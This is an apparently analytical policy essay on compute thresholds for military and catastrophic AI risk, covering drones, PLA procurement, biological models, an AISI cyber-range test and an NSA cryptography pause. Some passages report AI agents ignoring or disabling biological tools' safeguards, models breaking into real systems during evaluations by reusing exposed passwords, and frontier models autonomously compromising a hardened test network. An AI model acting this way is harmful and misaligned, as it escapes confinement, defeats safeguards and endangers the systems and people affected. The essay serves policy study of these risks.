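This evidence comes from a land war in which most drones fly tens of kilometres. An aircraft carrier in the Pacific is much harder to find and reach and has layers of defences, so the argument is considerably stronger for tanks and artillery than for the carriers Gupta and Reddie also mention.

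### Surveillance and signals

For the Chinese military, most of the public evidence comes from procurement notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. They include requests for face recognition, gait recognition (identifying people by how they walk) and tools that recover deleted data. Most of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The notices show only what units wanted, and they don't include classified projects.

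Probasco and colleagues give no compute figures for the surveillance systems, but face recognition uses image networks much like those that detect ships. Training a network as large as YOLOv8-large on about 5.6 million images, ten thousand times as many as in the Zhousidun run, would take 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/180 of 10^23 FLOP.

Some signals work needs just as little compute. Ukraine's Zvook system detects aircraft using microphones and a shoebox-sized computer, at around $500 per station. It covers about 20,000 square kilometres and can tell a cruise missile from a helicopter or a petrol-engined drone by sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train on.

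Analysts who work with text need larger models. The Ukrainian company Griselda uses AI to transcribe intercepted Russian calls and pull out names and other key facts, and its founder told CSIS that this cuts the human labour by 99%. In August 2025 a PLA unit requested a system that would use a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek to translate, extract key information and analyse flight paths. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, 2026) describes this request and several others for language models.

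### Planning and command

The PLA wants AI to support commanders' decisions partly because it sees weaknesses in its officer corps, according to Probasco and colleagues. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to forecast unrest and political tension from news and social media. McFaul and Bresnick found a later request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that PLA experts hope to go further and build DeepSeek into the whole chain from intelligence collection to command.

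An earlier case is ChatBIT, a military chatbot that Chinese researchers, some of them at PLA institutes, described in 2024. They built it on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Meta trained its early Llama models on one to two trillion tokens, so a model of that size would need 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The researchers only had to adapt the finished model, so they presumably used a small fraction of that compute.

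Newer open-weight models take more compute to train. DeepSeek-V3, the basis for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, activates about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10^24 operations. Later DeepSeek models may well have used more.

Russia, too, has chosen to adapt open-weight models, including Llama, France's Mistral and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. Its national AI strategy aims to raise the country's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop, or 10^18 operations per second, by 2030. At 0.073 exaflops, a run of 10^25 operations would occupy all of the country's capacity for more than four years. Yet Russia is one of the countries using AI most heavily in combat.

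### Weapons design and simulation

McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to model the electromagnetic and infrared characteristics of objects, which affect how visible the objects are to sensors. The laboratory wanted to use DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. Sixteen H100s could comfortably run or adapt these models. At their theoretical speed, they do about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year, so they would need about twenty years to reach 10^25 operations and two hundred to reach 10^26.

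Other requests did not involve training a large model. One, from July 2025, was for a server with Nvidia H20 chips to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which McFaul and Bresnick think could be used for weapons modelling. Another was for ten million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier able to provide V100 or A100 chips. A conventional physics simulation produces no trained model, so no training threshold applies to it, however many operations it takes.

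### What a training threshold misses

The estimates below assume 15 trillion training tokens for the Qwen and 70-billion-parameter models, about the amount that went into other recent open models.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Which of 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Zhousidun ship detector | 5.5 × 10^16 | None |
| The same detector, trained on COCO first | 3 × 10^19 | None |
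| Hypothetical face recogniser, 5.6 million images | 5.5 × 10^20 | None |
| 13-billion-parameter model of the kind behind ChatBIT | 0.8–1.6 × 10^23 | About 10^23 |
| Qwen-32B | 3 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 6 × 10^24 | 10^23 |

For narrow systems, military usefulness hardly depends on compute. All three thresholds miss drone guidance, target recognition, face recognition and acoustic detection. A government could catch the ship detector only by lowering the threshold to about 10^16 operations, which a single A100 performs in under a minute. Even that threshold would not separate military models from civilian ones, because a network that recognises tanks takes the same compute as one that recognises delivery vans. The two differ in their training images and their customers.

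A threshold of 10^23 would catch the recent language models that the PLA has asked for, along with many ordinary commercial ones, while thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 would catch none of the language models in the table. Catching the developer may not help much, because a military can download an open-weight model that someone else has trained. "DeepSeek-70B" most likely refers to a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further on answers from R1.

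### What chip controls can still limit

Supporters of chip controls accept that one drone needs little compute, but they argue that an army needs many models, must keep updating them and has to run them in many places at once. They say a shortage of chips could slow all of this.

McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing Chinese companies' work on general-purpose models should eventually slow the PLA, because companies, not the government, build China's best models and the PLA adopts them. They found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but they say that public documents cannot show how much of it the PLA uses. Gupta and Reddie reply that Chinese firms trained strong models such as Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 on chips that complied with the export rules. This shows that the rules of the time were not tight enough to prevent such models,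 but Chinese firms might still have done better with more chips.

Iteration speed matters less for narrow systems. Opponents keep changing their camouflage and decoys, so Ukrainian developers retrain their recognition models often. But an A100 could in theory repeat the whole Zhousidun run in about three minutes, and getting new footage and people to label it takes longer. The Russian company Kronshtadt offers a system called Mushtra-E that retrains drones' image-recognition networks on a unit's own footage, including a version for tactical units in the field.

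The argument from scale is stronger, because inference compute, the compute used to run a model, grows with the number of cameras and users. According to CSIS, a team in Ukraine's Defence Ministry analyses drone footage with small, accurate, specialised models. The analysis uses so much computing power that the team processes only the hardest recordings after a mission, such as low-resolution or high-altitude video.

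Surveillance needs much more compute. A government running YOLOv8-large on video from a million cameras at 30 frames per second would need about 5 × 10^18 operations per second, the theoretical speed of some 16,000 A100s. In a day the system would do about 4 × 10^23 operations, nearly 800 times the training compute of the hypothetical face recogniser. The government could greatly reduce the data-centre compute it needs by skipping frames, using a smaller network or putting a chip in each camera, but an export limit on data-centre chips would force it to do so.

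Language models for staff work would need less compute. If 100,000 officers each used a million tokens a day with a 70-billion-parameter model, they would need about 160 H100s running at theoretical speed, and several times as many in practice. A military could probably get that many even under tight controls, though AI agents working unattended would use many more tokens.

China can also substitute its own chips. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American ones. Many of the notices McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology, and a Reuters review of procurement notices and patents, published by Taipei Times (2025), found PLA affiliates both seeking and using Huawei chips. But the laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s made its request in 2025, when it could have asked for Huawei chips instead,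 so some units evidently still prefer Nvidia's.

Drones need large numbers of small chips. A million drones carrying one Jetson Orin each would have a great deal of computing power in total, but no single board would come near 4,800 TPP. A chip threshold does not restrict such boards, so governments have to rely on sanctions and end-use controls. Bondar traced 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems and found that, despite the sanctions, American companies had supplied 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, mostly ordinary commercial parts.

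## How much compute do catastrophically dangerous AI systems need?

A drone's guidance system needs so little compute that no enforceable threshold would catch it. Supporters of compute thresholds expect catastrophically dangerous systems to need much more. Executive Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act both put their main thresholds near or above the largest training runs of the time, which makes sense only if the worst risks begin there. That is a reasonable assumption about general-purpose models at any one moment, but the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. The assumption was doubtful from the start for biological models.

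### Why new dangers might appear at the frontier first

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, and that the leading companies keep building larger ones. New dangerous abilities will therefore probably appear first in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A regulator who watches only those models may see a danger before it spreads.

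High costs also keep the number of developers small. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024. When Hooker wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), no model in use had reached 10^26 operations, and only a handful had reached 10^25.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the capability levels that the largest AI companies use to judge biological danger in their general-purpose models. Anthropic has one level for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. According to an assessment quoted in the comparison, the wording of the higher level, taken "at face value", fits Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and many other models. "Significant help" is a loose standard, so this doesn't prove that those models are catastrophically dangerous, but it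 does suggest that such help is no longer confined to one or two leading systems.

### Biological models and the 10^23 threshold

Biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences, much as language models learn from text. Researchers use them to predict a protein's shape, to design new proteins and to estimate what a mutation will do. The lower threshold in Executive Order 14110, 10^23 operations, applied only to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data".

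The order did not explain the number, but a threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered no biological model. The largest one then known was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. According to *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a 2024 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, its developers trained it on 768 A100 chips for more than five months, using about 6 × 10^23 operations. That is six times the biological threshold and about 1/170 of the general one. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the biological threshold.

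Larger models followed. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, used about 10^24 operations for the largest version of its protein model ESM3. The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, trained the larger version of its DNA model Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single DNA letter. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

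| Model | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-15B | Proteins | Between 10^22 and 10^23 | No |
| Galactica-120B | Mostly text, some biological data | Over 10^23 | Yes, but probably exempt as not primarily biological |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | About 10^24 | Yes |
| Evo 2, larger version | DNA | About 2 × 10^24 | Yes |

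All five are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even though they are at the top of their field. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some general-purpose language models. Where developers of biological models reported enough to estimate training compute, the estimates ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, and the largest training runs used about a hundredth as much compute as those for frontier language models. That gap is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold each year since 2021, while Heim and Koessler estimate about fourfold annual growth for notable AI models in general. Specialised protein models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, use roughly a tenth as much compute as the leading protein language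 models, and their compute grows more slowly.

The 10^23 threshold could therefore be both too low and too high. Hooker thinks it may be too low, because the models that had crossed it did not appear riskier than earlier ones. It may also be too high, because a specialised tool far below 10^23 can still do one dangerous task well. Epoch AI says that data limits biological models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for the capabilities relevant to misuse.

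The word "primarily" created another gap. A developer could keep biological data under half of the training material and be subject only to the general threshold. Galactica, a scientific language model from Meta, probably avoided the biological threshold this way. Epoch AI calculated that a language model trained with 10^25 operations would typically use around ten trillion tokens, enough to include all seven billion or so known protein sequences as a minority of the data. The developer of such a model would not have had to report it.

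Biological models also don't have the high training costs that keep small developers below a general threshold. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000. Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10^24 costs in the high millions of dollars, which implies several hundred thousand for 10^23. A university department or a start-up could afford either amount, and universities build most of the published biological models.

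### How dangerous the biological tools are

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have made the broadest assessment. They identified 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools and scored 57 of the most advanced. Zakaria's (2026) slides, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, list the scoring criteria, which include capabilities relevant to misuse and how mature and available each tool is. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 were rated Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The 57 tools came from 24 countries, and more than 60% of the Red ones were open source.

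A Red rating is a judgement about what a tool could contribute to and doesn't show that anyone could make a weapon with it. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from an American consortium of engineering biologists, concluded that current tools may not merit managed access, in which someone must approve each user, and that academic groups couldn't afford to run such a system. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the published studies and found no immediate risk from either language models or biological tools. Its verdict on language models is out of date because they have improved greatly since then, but the risk from biological tools is more open to dispute.

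In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead writes that chatbots might help novices do what experts can already do, while biological tools might let experts make something worse than any known pathogen. At the time, novices were unlikely to use the biological tools successfully because the tools required both biological knowledge and programming skill.

AI agents, general-purpose models that can plan and operate other software, are lowering that barrier. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes tests in which agents could already choose and run several biological tools at a basic level. It also cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore or disable the tools' built-in safeguards. A novice with such an agent relies on two models: the agent, perhaps trained with more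 than 10^26 operations, and a biological tool trained with far fewer than 10^23. A general threshold covers the agent, and its developer can refuse dangerous requests or monitor for them. This is a good argument for tracking frontier models, but it weakens once people can download an equally capable agent and run it themselves.

### The resemblance to specialised military systems

Biological tools can fall below a general compute threshold, as ship detectors and drone guidance do. The smallest runs in Epoch AI's database used about 10^17 operations, roughly twice as many as the Zhousidun ship detector, and a single A100 could do that many in under six minutes. For both biological and military systems, good data is harder to get than compute. The harmful and beneficial versions also look alike. For example, a tool that predicts how a virus could evade immunity is useful to vaccine designers.

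Biology offers more chances to intervene later. A guidance model becomes part of a weapon as soon as someone loads it onto an armed drone, but someone with a pathogen design still has to make the organism. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats risk as depending on the user's expertise and intent, access to laboratory equipment and materials, and safeguards, as well as the model's capabilities.

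Governments could also control access to scarce biological data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes sorting biological data into levels by hazard. Under this proposal, researchers could train models on the most hazardous data only in secure computing environments without open internet access. The rule would apply to small models as well as large ones, though governments can't recall data that is already public.

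### How capability falls below a fixed threshold

General-purpose models fit a compute threshold better, but developers and users can reach the same capability with ever less training compute. Better algorithms are the most gradual cause. If they have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, they cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold every thirty months. A developer in April 2026 would then need only about 10^25 operations to match a model that took 10^26 in October 2023, when President Biden signed his order, and a developer in October 2028 would need about 10^24.

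Distillation is faster. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then uses its outputs to train a smaller "student". The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that the student can be nearly as capable as the teacher while staying under the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but this may not change the outcome. For example, training a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations. If the teacher wrote one trillion of those tokens, using 200 billion parameters for each, that would add about 4 × 10^23, since running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. The total would be about 1.1 × 10^24, roughly a ninth of the threshold. The student would cross it only if the regulator also counted the teacher's own training.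 Fenwick notes that the EU can still classify such a model as high-impact on other evidence, such as benchmarks.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, lets people cheaply improve a model that someone else has paid to train. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. At the top of that range, a model pre-trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would perform like an unimproved model pre-trained with 10^26.

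Fine-tuning can also undo safeguards. The developers of Evo 2 and of the open-weight version of ESM3 left certain viral and other pathogen sequences out of the training data. Epoch AI warns that when a model's weights are public, someone with suitable data can restore a capability the developer withheld. Only 3.2% of the models in Epoch AI's database had any documented safeguards, and more than half of those were frontier language models.

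Inference compute adds capability after training has finished. A user can let a model reason for longer, or run it many times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, sixty independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success without any more training compute. However, the user must be able to recognise the successful attempt. That is easy for a computer program that either runs or doesn't, but a biologist may need weeks of laboratory work to check a design, so repeated attempts probably help less in biology.

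Prices give a rough idea of how fast these methods add up. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. The underlying report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), averages over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

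A 13-fold fall in these prices doesn't mean that a training threshold should fall 13-fold, because they are the prices of running models, and they also reflect cheaper chips and perhaps competition between sellers. The rate also varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another. But Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls six times faster than the price of computing, so most of the fall must come from something other than chips, largely from better and smaller models.

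### How long the frontier keeps its lead

A regulator who finds a dangerous ability in a frontier model has some time before anyone can download a model that matches it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity by comparing the best open-weight model with the closed frontier.

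Some of these open-weight models may have taken more than 10^25 operations to train, so smaller models are better evidence of how close to the frontier a model below a compute threshold can get. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks. Such a card can hold a model of at most some tens of billions of parameters. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU threshold.

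A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can match a benchmark score first reached above that threshold within about a year. Small models take longer to catch up in cybersecurity, which suggests that benchmarks may overstate how well they do on long, practical tasks. Even so, a threshold at the frontier gives a regulator months of warning rather than lasting control.

### Hooker's criticism and the reply

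Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, the AI company Cohere's research lab, concluded that the way governments were using compute thresholds was "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence is that small models have improved. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion.

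She also argues that nobody can say where a threshold should be. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26. The rules were also unclear about what to count. Some models send each input to only a few of their internal "expert" networks, and the rules didn't specify whether to count the training of every expert. They also didn't specify how to count a product that combines several models, each below the threshold.

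Heim and Koessler accept much of this and cite Hooker when they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. But they reply that she misjudges the purpose of a threshold, since a first filter can tolerate many false alarms. Comparisons like the one between Aya 23 and BLOOM also mix models from different years, so they don't show that a developer could cut training compute today without losing capability.

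For general-purpose models, Heim and Koessler have the better argument, provided that regulators revise the number and attach only light duties to it. They limit their defence of compute thresholds to those models and leave dangerous low-compute models to other rules, so it doesn't cover biological tools. Hooker's objection to fixed numbers still holds, and the lags measured since she wrote strengthen it.

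She proposes a threshold that moves automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index of several other measures. A percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But the threshold would rise as training runs grew, releasing last year's models from scrutiny even though they had become no safer. Heim and Koessler list algorithmic progress as a reason to lower a threshold, and better defences in society or evidence that the models above it are harmless as reasons to raise it. Which reasons should prevail depends partly on which catastrophe the regulator fears.

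### Misuse and loss of control

A small group that wants to cause an epidemic needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. The danger from a given capability doesn't shrink when newer models overtake it, and it grows as more people gain access. A threshold aimed at misuse should therefore fall as algorithms improve, unless defences improve as well. If algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every nine months, the threshold should fall by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Eventually it would cover so many developers that nobody could enforce it. Goodman and colleagues found the same limit for supercomputers in 1995.

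Before that point, governments would need controls on something other than compute. Halstead recommends requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report with nine measures, including protecting biological tools and datasets and disrupting access to the materials for a weapon.

In a loss of control, an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. This can happen without a malicious user, but it probably requires strong planning and the ability to act without supervision. These abilities are likely to appear first in the most capable models, possibly within the developer before any release. A model a year behind the frontier is less worrying because people have watched it operate and can use stronger models to monitor it. A threshold aimed at loss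 of control could therefore rise with the frontier, by about fourfold a year on Heim and Koessler's figures.

If both thresholds began at 10^26, after two years the misuse threshold would fall to about 1.6 × 10^25 and the loss-of-control threshold would rise to about 1.6 × 10^27, a hundredfold gap. The rates may well change, but the thresholds would move apart as long as frontier training runs kept growing and methods kept improving.

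The division isn't perfect. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people could modify open-weight models and connect them to outside tools in ways that get around safeguards, which adds to the risk of losing control of older models too. Training compute also doesn't measure how many copies of a model are running, though a thousand copies working together may be much harder to control than one. A threshold on a data centre's speed would come closer to measuring that.

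Expert groups, such as state weapons programmes, are the hardest to constrain with any training-compute threshold. They can use specialised biological tools without a chatbot's help, and they already have the laboratories and trained staff that a lone novice lacks.

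## Where do military value and catastrophic danger come from the same models?

The case for a single threshold is strongest for general-purpose frontier models. If the models most useful to armed forces are also most likely to help cause a catastrophe, one threshold could mark both military value and catastrophic danger, at least at the top of the compute range. Cyber operations are the best example. An intelligence agency would like a model that can break into a rival's well-defended network without human help, but criminals could use the same model to attack a hospital.

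### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The test used a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to attack. AISI spent five months on the range with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. AISI had left a weak path for the models to find in earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one.

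*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test network, which belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Its Windows machines fall into three separately administered groups, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, computers sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and protective software runs on the machines. The model starts on a Linux machine that can reach the network but has no login for it. It has to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research group's main administrator account. AISI gave the models no instructions beyond that objective.

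| Model (all from OpenAI) | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Both successful models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a true success rate as low as 78% would produce that result about one time in twenty, but the difference hardly matters to an attacker who can try again for $168.

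No model had completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network, until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also solved an industrial control range that no earlier model had solved.

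The step from no successes to complete success probably exaggerates how suddenly the underlying skill improved, because a model gets credit on a range only for finishing the whole attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, reports a less abrupt gain on 226 separate challenges, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But a real break-in also either succeeds or fails, so the range may come closer to what a victim would experience.

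AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is evidence mainly for the second ability.

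### What AISI left out of the test

Some of AISI's choices made the attack easier. The range had automated protection but nobody watching the alarms, and a competent security team would have had time to notice an attack that lasts fifteen hours. The machines also lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well inside the simulation.

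A mistake in the router's settings helped the models more directly. They could disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach the protected servers without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The test is therefore better evidence that the models can take over a hardened network once they have a foothold than that they can break into one from outside. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and, unlike them, had no cloud services.

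AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so members of the public who ask GPT-6.2 Astra to do the same thing should get a different response. But a thief who stole the model's weights could remove the safeguards, and a government that wanted the model for its own hackers would presumably ask for a version without them, so the test conditions are about right for both. The test may still have understated the danger, because AISI did not measure how much the models could help a skilled human attacker, and it noted that better tools or a bigger budget might improve their results.

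Running such an attack takes very little compute. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If the model used a trillion parameters for each token, which is only a guess, the whole run would take about 1.5 × 10^20 operations. One A100 could do that in under six days at its theoretical peak speed, though a model of that size would need many chips to hold it in memory. Limits on chips can therefore slow a rival who wants to train such a model, but they would do little to stop a rival who had stolen one from running it.

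### Attacks outside the laboratory

Officials and companies expect these abilities to reach attackers soon. The NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covers an August letter in which more than 100 companies said that organisations such as hospitals and water treatment plants had only months to prepare.

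The attacks seen so far look different. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but attacks had not risen to match. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise since September. The NCSC attributed it largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew about.

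A threshold at the frontier would do little about those attacks, except perhaps where criminals were buying resold access to a frontier model, but it would give warning of future ones. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, as Barry estimated, anyone could download a model close to GPT-6.2 Astra in cyber ability by about the middle of 2027.

The same skills could make losing control of a model more dangerous. Martin's September article also describes how models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but a model that can break into hardened networks could do far more damage in a similar accident and would be harder to confine.

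### The cryptography episode

American officials soon had to deal with a single discovery that mattered for both aims. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had presented attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. Later that year, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the government.

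The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the *New York Times* story of 3 December, reports that the agency also wanted any later work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. The companies had not broken the internet's encryption, but they believed they plausibly could if they used enough compute.

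In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies said that the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography. They did not mention a pause, but two days later Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, relayed a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research, Google in November and Anthropic in October.

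If an AI model found a way to break widely used encryption, a supporter of strategic denial would want to use it to read a rival's messages and keep the rival from getting it. Someone worried about catastrophe would fear criminals using it against banks and power grids. Both would want the model and its findings locked up, so one rule requiring strong security would satisfy both. Code-breaking was also a justification for limiting supercomputer exports in the 1990s, but the public had much less to lose from a broken cipher then.

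They might disagree about what to do next. People can protect themselves only if they know which systems to replace, so reducing the risk means telling defenders early, but an agency that breaks codes has a reason to keep quiet. In this case the NSA did publicly warn people to change systems, and VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than the companies had expected. It is also considering rules that would give it a first look at any significant finding, require security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work, and limit what commercial users of AI can do in this field.

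None of these measures depends on a compute threshold. The companies reported a discovery, and the NSA responded to the subject of the research. VandeHei writes that the agency also examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Training compute could help officials decide which models to examine, but it excludes the compute a company later spends on attacking one cipher, which appears to be the remaining obstacle to a working attack.

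### Frontier models in American military and intelligence work

The US government also buys frontier models. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, models for national security customers, and said that agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using them. The next month the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a platform that first offered Google's Gemini to about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors.

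The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that the military had used Claude, through software from the data company Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In March the *Washington Post* reported that Claude was helping to suggest and rank targets for American strikes on Iran, as part of a targeting system called Maven. These reports don't show how much worse the planners would have done with an older or smaller model.

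The department evidently valued the model enough to dispute the terms of its use. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. When they failed to agree in early 2026, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk.

Much of this work depends little on the abilities that make a model catastrophically dangerous. A staff officer who wants a summary of fifty intelligence reports needs accuracy and a secure connection, and a model some way behind the frontier could probably do the job. The overlap is greatest in cyber operations, where a military unit would want the same ability to break into hardened systems that makes a model dangerous.

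### The argument for a decisive advantage

Some strategists think the overlap goes well beyond hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower every other state, chiefly by inventing new weapons faster than rivals could respond. Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

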